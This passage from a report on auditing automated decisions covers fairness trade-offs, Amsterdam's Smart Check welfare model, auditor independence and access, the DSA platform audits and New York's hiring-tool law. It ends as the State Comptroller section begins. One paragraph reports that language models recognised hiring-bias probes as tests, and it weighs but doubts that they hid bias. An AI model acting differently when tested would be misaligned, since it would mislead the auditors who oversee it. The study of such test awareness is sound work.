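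The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in a 2017 paper on predicting reoffending. If p differs between two groups, a model cannot have the same false discovery rate, true positive rate and false positive rate in both, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or its flags are always wrong. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores in 2016. It has three conditions: a score of, say, 30% means a 30% chance in every group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in every group, and people who turn out negative also have the same average score in every group. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal p or the prediction is perfect.

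The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but they allow a change that narrows several gaps together. They therefore do not imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The following table compares the original model with two invented ones, with p kept at 59.7% and 47.0%.

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | FDR 36%, TPR 52% in both | FDR 10%, TPR 90% in both |
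|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 0 | 0 |

Every gap is smaller in both hypothetical models than in the original. The more accurate one would wrongly flag about 15% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 9% of blameless Dutch ones. Their ratio would still be 1.67, because it depends only on p when the other two rates are equal across groups, but far fewer people in either group would be wrongly flagged. These figures don't show that anyone could have built so accurate a model from Amsterdam's data, but a city that believes the whack-a-mole account might not look for one.

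### What the labels recorded

So far p has meant the share of people truly worth investigating, but in practice it was the share city staff had labelled as such. Pulitzer Center reports that Sennay Ghebreab, whose lab at the University of Amsterdam advised on the project, warned that a model trained on past investigations would inherit past bias. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to rate that group as riskier.

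A test that uses the same labels will not find this error, because it counts the model as correct whenever it repeats the caseworkers' mistake. Suppose that only 47% of non-Dutch applicants were really worth investigating, the same share as among Dutch applicants, and that staff had wrongly labelled another 127 in every 1,000 as worth investigating. If the model flagged those 127 at the same rate as others with that label, about 75 of the 354 "rightly flagged" people would in fact have been wrongly flagged. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be about 47%, not 33%. That is higher than the Dutch figure of 40%, so non-Dutch applicants would do worse on the one measure where they had seemed to do better.

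The labels may have been accurate, and the two groups may really have differed. People who are new to a welfare system might make more mistakes on the forms, for example. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, explains that nobody can settle this from the dataset alone, since it depends on what the labels measure. People would have to judge a sample of the cases again, ideally without knowing the applicants' nationality or the original verdict.

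Labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Weerts discusses a widely used American system for allocating extra medical care that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Because less money was spent on patients of colour, they received lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. A test of how well the system predicted costs could have shown that it was accurate without revealing this problem.

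Caseworkers can select some groups for checks far more often than others. When the Dutch student-finance agency DUO checked whether students really lived away from their parents, staff selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. A model trained on those visits would have far more data on one group than on the other.

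Finding such a pattern usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations lack that information or a legal basis for using it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests DUO's risk profile, a simple set of rules in use from 2012 to 2023, for bias using a method that needs no demographic data. The method searches for clusters of similar cases with unusual results. A person must then work out who is in the cluster and whether there is a good reason for the difference. Amsterdam could make the comparison directly because it had figures for citizenship, gender, age and parenthood.

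### Reweighting the data

The Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. It tried reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 cases from non-Western nationals were worth investigating, and 40 of 100 from Western nationals. The team could count each non-Western case worth investigating as 0.83 of a case and each of the other non-Western cases as 1.25, and do the reverse for Western cases. Each group would then count as 50 cases worth investigating and 50 not worth investigating, so the model would gain less from features that happen to reveal nationality.

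Reweighting removed most of the measured bias by nationality. In the new test, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. Pulitzer Center reports that internal testing also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In spring 2023 the city entered Smart Check in the national algorithm register. The city's listed advantages included that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it judged applications better than staff. The register now marks the tool as out of use but still lists both advantages.

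The correction widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, so there was a trade-off in this case, even though it was not mathematically inevitable. It also widened a gap the city had not looked for, as the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages for migrants and non-migrants could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. Each added characteristic multiplies the combinations and leaves fewer people in each, so testing them all soon becomes impossible.

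Reweighting also assumes that the labels reflect unfair treatment. Giving them less weight corrects a distortion if caseworkers treated non-Western applicants unfairly, but teaches the model to ignore the difference if it was real. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, draws lessons from Weerts's study in its *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026). It warns that technical corrections of this sort are often ineffective and can make discrimination worse, because they usually ignore its cause.

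### The live pilot

The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city says it began in April.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the reweighted model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also increased the number of investigations, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

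The city's own account is more positive. According to the project page on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the evaluation's underlying figures. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center story, based on the same investigation, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse is right, there were no human decisions on the same applications, so the city could have compared the model only with caseworkers' results from another period, when the applicants may have been different.

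Whether a 22% difference is inconclusive depends on how many wrong flags lie behind it. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80 people. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so the difference might be noise or a real bias. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would mean 160 men and 195 women, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 4% of the time.

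With thousands of people in each group, even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant, as Weerts notes, so someone still has to decide whether it matters. A large gap may also have an explanation. In Weerts's invented hiring example, software selects 60% of the men and 33% of the women. Among applicants with much experience, it selects 80% of both, and among those with little experience, it selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women. Most of the overall gap therefore reflects experience, but whether the employer may rely on experience is a legal question.

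Under Dutch equality law, a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens concludes that fairness measures can contribute to that assessment but cannot prove or rule out discrimination on their own, and that no threshold works for every case. In cases of statistical doubt, it advises leaving the variable out. If nobody can find a way to stop an unjustified over-selection, the organisation may not use the algorithm.

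### Why the live results differed from the tests

A test result holds for new cases only if they resemble the test cases in the ways that matter. In Amsterdam, one difference between the training cases and the live ones was known from the start. The training cases were files that caseworkers had already picked out as suspicious, so more than half were worth investigating, while the live model had to screen everyone who applied.

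Such a change can have a drastic effect even if the model itself works as well as before. The original model flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who were worth investigating and 26% of those who were not. With 470 of every 1,000 applicants worth investigating, it made 209 correct flags and 137 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 40%. If only 70 per 1,000 were worth investigating, the same model would make about 31 correct flags and 240 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 89%.

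Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot and that the city could easily have raised it. Doing so would have led to fewer investigations, but the model would also have missed more of the cases it was supposed to find. The threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

Nobody has established why the measured bias changed, but there are several possible explanations. The people who applied in mid-2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, so that a correction fitted to the earlier applicants went too far with the new ones. Part of the change may have been chance. The standard of judgement may also have changed. Experts had reviewed the earlier flags knowing that nothing would happen to the applicants, while in the pilot working investigators judged real cases. If the investigators were stricter or more lenient with some groups, the measured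 bias would have changed even if the model's behaviour had not.

To separate these explanations, the city would have needed a random sample of all applications, including those the model had not flagged, with several people judging each file independently. Such a sample would also have made the other error rates more reliable. A tester can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share by following up only the flagged people. But the false positive rate and the true positive rate also depend on unflagged people, and if nobody examines them, the tester has to assume that they were fine.

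The possibility of such changes is a reason to keep testing after launch. In October 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority advised public bodies that use risk profiling without specific legislation to identify and address discrimination risks beforehand, then check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) disputes other parts of that advice but reports that the regulator saw the assessment as a continuing process rather than box-ticking. Under that approach, Amsterdam's reweighted results would have been provisional and the pilot the first of many checks.

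### Did the testing fail?

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped it, and the city council agreed the following April. The manager of the pilot, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. No test could have given the city that certainty, because testing on a finite sample can at most show that any bias is probably smaller than some amount. A city has to decide beforehand how much bias it would tolerate.

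One reading of the outcome is that testing failed. Amsterdam had consulted experts, chosen an explainable model, measured its bias, corrected it and measured again, yet the corrected model still went wrong within months. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. By then it had also told the public, based on the early tests, that the model was fairer and better than its staff.

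The other reading is that testing worked, because the city found the problem after 1,600 applications and stopped. This seems the better reading of the pilot, though not of the tests before it. The pilot was also a test, and it revealed a problem that the historical data could not show. Robodebt, by contrast, continued for more than two years after the first tribunal ruling against it. But the applicants in Amsterdam's pilot needed money to live on, and some of them faced investigations they did not deserve. The city could have collected the same evidence while hiding the model's scores from investigators, at least until it knew that the bias was under control.

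Testing also could not answer the objection of the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the screening itself, so an even distribution of errors would not have satisfied it. In March 2022, before the model had scored any live applications, the council called for the project to stop. It argued that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables on the council's advice, but went ahead with the project.

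When the pilot stopped, caseworkers went back to doing the first screening, and the city's own test had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described this to the reporters as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

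## What must an auditor be able to examine?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check itself and disclosed results that embarrassed the city. Applicants elsewhere can't count on that, so an outside auditor has to be able to check. What the auditor can find depends on who pays them and what the organisation lets them see.

### Who audits, and what they audit

Several kinds of auditor could examine the bank's loan model. The bank's internal audit department knows the systems and can see almost everything, but it reports to the bank's directors. A consultancy brings outside skills, but the bank chose it, pays it and can replace it next year. An independent auditor, such as a regulator's inspector or a university team with its own funding, loses nothing by reporting problems.

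The labels used for auditors can mislead readers about their independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, notes that companies sometimes call their internal audit teams independent. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, use "second-party" for audits by customers or business partners and "third-party" for audits by independent certification bodies or public authorities, but the firm being certified usually pays the certification body. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents specified no auditor role at all and that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

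Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of a management system checks whether the bank has a policy on AI, a person responsible for it, a procedure for assessing risks and records showing that staff follow the procedure. An audit of outcomes checks how often the bank wrongly refuses applicants, and which applicants it wrongly refuses. A bank that reviews its model every quarter and keeps minutes of every meeting could pass the first audit while its model wrongly refuses thousands of people.

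ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international management-system standard. A certificate under it shows that an organisation's arrangements for managing AI meet the standard. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for the certifiers to the general rules for certification bodies. Its publishers say that it supports certifiers' "competence, consistency and reliability" (IEC, 2025) and is meant to make them rigorous enough to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI (ISO, 2025). Meeting either standard does not show that a particular model is accurate or fair, and does not replace the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

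### What each level of access reveals

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI systems could mostly only send questions and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this "black-box" access was too little. They contrasted it with "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and details of how people use the system. For decisions about people, it helps to divide the material a little differently, because a manual may describe a procedure that staff do not follow.

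| What the auditor can examine | Faults this can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Wrong answers to cases with a known right answer; different results for applicants who differ only in name | Errors in the training labels; rare failures; what staff do with the result |
| Records and documents | No legal basis; forbidden inputs; skipped tests; ignored warnings | Software that behaves differently from its description |
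| Data and model internals | Unrepresentative cases; doubtful labels; features that stand in for nationality or sex | Misuse by staff; a change in who applies |
| Staff and live use | Reviews that are a formality; overrides that favour one group; errors that appear after launch | Differences too small to detect in the available cases |

Outputs alone can expose a serious fault. If an auditor had entered the details of a claimant with irregular wages who owed nothing, Robodebt's calculation would have produced a debt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to outputs as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system and the auditor can easily repeat the queries.

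Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this approach in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to test language models that screen job applicants. They gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for a name common among either Black or White Americans, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often. The models released from 2024 onwards showed either no detectable gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-coded names. An audit of one version may therefore be a useless or even misleading guide to its successor.

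The result also depends on what accompanies the CV. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias in controlled tests. But when *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and demands such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates of up to 12% appeared. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that assertive wording in job adverts lowered the scores of female candidates. More communal wording partly reversed this, an effect that an auditor using a single, neutrally worded advert would have missed.

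To examine the audit method itself, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The models always ranked four identical applications equally when only the names differed, and when asked an open question about the request's purpose, their answers usually identified it as a test of bias. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal ranks may reflect equal merit rather than an attempt to conceal bias during a test.

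When the applications varied in quality, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 rank positions, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect. An auditor who always listed the same group first could mistake this advantage for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran stress that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair.

Documents can reveal what is hard to see in outputs. The Australian department's files contained tribunal rulings against income averaging, and the Dutch tax authority's files contained Sandra Palmen's memo. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own test results help auditors focus on what the developer did not test, and show how the developer responded to bad findings. But an auditor who has only documents has to trust that they are accurate.

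An auditor would have needed the case files to question the caseworkers' labels in Amsterdam. Auditors can also learn from a model's internals. Anyone who sees the weight of 1.2 in the loan formula can work out how a missed payment affects any applicant. Language models are much harder to read, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* located patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender. Neutralising these patterns brought the hiring gaps below 2.5% in every test.

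Much of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access concerns hidden dangerous abilities and inputs designed to make a model fail. Those matter less for a welfare model with 15 features. An auditor of such a model would probably learn more from 200 well-chosen case files than from unrestricted access to its code.

Watching people work is the slowest method and the hardest to replace. The Dutch officials who checked risky applications did not know why the model had selected those applications. An auditor could have learned this by asking one of the officials. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit finding should cover only the version, setting and group of people that the auditor examined. Auditors with excellent access can still lack independence. The same paper reports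 that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, and that tensions over publishing the findings soon followed.

### How many applicants an audit needs

Suppose an employer's software selects 10% of men and 8% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. An auditor wants to tell this from chance. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when the true rates are equal, and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

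n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, which gives about 3,200 men and 3,200 women.

An employer with 200 male and 200 female applicants a year would need 16 years to collect them. With one year's data, an auditor would have about an 11% chance of detecting the difference. The women's selection rate would have to fall to about 3% for that chance to reach 80%. Failing to detect a difference at this employer is therefore almost no evidence of fairness, and auditors cannot confidently assess small deployers one by one from their selection rates.

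Tests with invented applicants need smaller samples, because both members of a pair have the same qualifications. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them only the White-coded candidate got an interview, and in 443 only the Black-coded one did. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If outcomes within pairs differ that often, about 1,100 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more pairs. Two other models showed gaps of about 0.4 points, and even with 24,024 pairs each, neither gap was statistically significant after correcting for having tested 14 models.

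Paired tests leave out the employer's real applicants, its cut-off and its recruiters. An auditor could instead pool the records of many employers that use the same product, and the provider is well placed to collect them. But pooling can hide bias, because software that favours men at one firm and women at another may look fair on average. For small employers, it makes sense to combine a large audit of the provider's model with a smaller check of how each employer has set it up.

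### What the platform audits have shown

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. These audits mostly concern content and advertising, not jobs or benefits, but they show what happens when a law demands audits and lets the audited firm choose and pay the auditor. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

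Platforms must give auditors all relevant data, so access was not the main legal obstacle. Yet Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY, in its YouTube audit, declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". For Facebook, EY copied the law's wording as its audit criteria and added the company's own definitions where they existed. An auditor who accepts a company's reading of the law checks only whether the company follows that reading.

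Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had examined the same duties. One provision bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Meta's auditors accepted the age that users had entered as sufficient. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the platform separated minors from adults, but published no method or accuracy figures. On a different duty, TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted that it could not establish whether users' controls over recommendations had worked throughout the audit period. In the public reports, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar gaps in the evidence. The confidential versions may describe more testing.

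*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors had verified transparency practices.

X's dealings with its auditors show the conflict of interest most clearly. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that a platform with deficiencies must correct them and document what it did. Albert reports that X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing an open European Commission investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO followed the guidance of an accounting-industry group and withheld conclusions on duties under investigation. The switch does not prove that X wanted a milder opinion, since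 companies change auditors for many reasons and some EU audit rules require rotation. But the law let X replace a critical auditor with one whose professional group had already advised against giving conclusions on duties under investigation.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) finds "steady improvement" between the first two rounds. Positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, and the percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Platforms may have improved, but auditors may also have become more lenient or more likely to abstain. X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in the second round. Even so, paid auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative opinion overall.

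*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, because the site still refused to introduce site-wide age verification despite the auditor's earlier criticism.

### How to make auditors independent

The best evidence that a different arrangement works comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there chose their own pollution auditors and often paid them less than it cost to take the measurements. The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

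For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other experts recheck 20% of their visits. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. The reports became much more accurate, and the plants cut their pollution. A separate trial that roughly doubled government inspections had no significant effect on pollution.

Duflo and colleagues simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, paid and rechecked, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness. Someone who rechecks a hiring audit needs the same version of the model and must agree with the first auditor about which error rate to compare. But auditors in both fields have the same incentive to please a paying client. A regulator could assign auditors from a list and charge firms a standard fee.

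*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes milder safeguards, including public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client, limits on selling other services to the client, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the client. These safeguards weaken the ties between auditor and client but still let the client choose its auditor.

Accreditation is a way to check auditors' competence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of AI assurance services on the British market was unclear, and that none of the organisations issuing certificates of competence in the field was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, but judged the market too immature for either to deliver its full benefits. It chose to build a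 profession first, starting with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and a map of the information they require. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

BCS, the professional body for IT, was chairing the consortium responsible for this work by September 2026, according to *One year on*, an event page from the technology trade association techUK. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. The roadmap leaves out certification of AI products and does not oblige anyone to commission an audit or open their files. A British job applicant could therefore be assessed by software that no outsider has examined, however well qualified the country's auditors were.

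California has taken a similar first step. Kalkar and colleagues report that a 2026 law lets the state designate qualified verification organisations but does not require developers or deployers to use one, and that a companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. New York City, by contrast, requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

Liability could deter careless work, but it can also make auditors timid. Albert suggests that DSA auditors withheld opinions partly because they feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed. A better rule would hold auditors liable for positive conclusions they lacked the evidence to support, and would protect them when reasonable conclusions later prove wrong.

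Published reports let others judge the auditor. Holznagel, and Solarova and colleagues, could criticise the DSA audits only because the law makes platforms publish them. But KPMG found that the reports disclosed their testing methods inconsistently. Unless a report states the auditor's level of access, the tests and the number of cases, a reader cannot tell whether an audit that found no problems was thorough.

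### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Firms worry that auditors will leak valuable information. Casper and colleagues cite Google's claim, made while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The Robodebt example shows that this is sometimes true, but such tests would not have uncovered mistaken labels in Amsterdam.

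Casper and colleagues answer the secrecy objection with several safeguards. Auditors can run analyses through a remote connection that prevents them from copying the model, or work under a confidentiality agreement in a secure room on the firm's premises, much as nuclear inspectors already work on site. Firms already run a similar risk with their employees, who know the same secrets and whom rivals regularly try to recruit. Making remote access both secure and flexible is still an unsolved technical problem, so some audits will need the secure room.

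Privacy is a more serious objection, because the people in the files did not agree to let an auditor read them. A firm can instead run the auditor's code on its own computers and return only totals, as Amsterdam did with outsiders' tests. The auditor must then check that the firm used the right files and model version, perhaps by inspecting a random sample on site. The UK roadmap also mentions a pilot of secure computing environments for evaluating AI, run by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

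The cost of audits weighs most on small firms. The roadmap cites a cybersecurity scheme in which certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve independent audits for riskier uses, so a model might need one to screen job applicants but not to draft emails. Charging the provider for the main audit would also spread the cost. Testing a model on a thousand pairs of invented applicants takes only 2,000 queries, and hundreds of employers could rely on the result if they used the same version with similar settings.

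## Have audits required by law protected job applicants?

New York City was the first place to make companies commission independent bias audits of their hiring software. It enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. More than three years later, nobody can show that the law has reduced discrimination, partly because few employers have published an audit.

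### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law applies to early screening as well as the final choice. It does not cover software that searches a CV database for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job, according to DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

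An employer has to comply if the job is based at a New York City office, even part time, or is remote but attached to one. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race before using it and every year after that, and must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough.

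The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability. The employer does not have to offer a human assessment to applicants without grounds for an accommodation, so if they object to the software, their only option may be to apply elsewhere.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $547,500, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. All these duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor. (Whether vendors are liable for discrimination is a separate question, which a lawsuit against the software company Workday has raised.)

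### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software advances 120 men and 72 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

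The figure of 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. In the example, the employer would have fallen below 0.8 if it had advanced one fewer woman. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". Its future weight is uncertain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that enforcement based on adverse impact contradicts the main federal statute.

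Local Law 144 adopts the calculation but sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, as DCWP points out, but a different city agency handles those complaints.

A pass mark of 0.8 would also have problems, because the ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If software gives everyone a 30% chance of selection, and 500 people from one group and 50 from another apply, the smaller group's ratio will fall below 0.8 about 18% of the time by chance. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the software selects 30% of the men and 25% of the women, the ratio is 0.83. The software would pass, even though it selected 500 fewer women and chance could hardly explain the difference.

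Audits can also miss disparities when a tool produces a score instead of a decision. The auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, the audit reports a ratio of 1, meaning parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 4% ÷ 16%, or 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

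### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers about anything missing. Of the 391 employers, 18 had published audit reports and 13 had published notices, but only 11 had published both. The proportions were similar among the 267 employers with openings in the city, of which 14 had published audits and 12 had published notices.

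An outsider cannot tell why an employer has no audit on its website. The employer may not use such a tool, may believe that the law does not cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and because of it the study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent by email. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about jobs in warehouses or restaurants.

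Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. At least one employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, so an employer's lawyers may reasonably think that a city fine is the smaller risk.

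Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits in 44 reports, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can be spread across many audits. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

The ratios are also less certain than they look, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. Suppose the software selected 120 of 400 men and 81 of 300 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If those 100 were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would drop from 27% to about 20%, and their ratio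 to 0.68. If they were all women and all selected, the ratio would rise to 1.51.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group, as the worst case assumes. If those applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure would be 28%, which still makes many favourable results doubtful.

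Some audits hardly examined the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and the city has set no standards for that data. One audit used applicant scores produced by a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

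Researchers also cannot easily follow a tool over time. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and repeated the DCWP's check of 32 companies.

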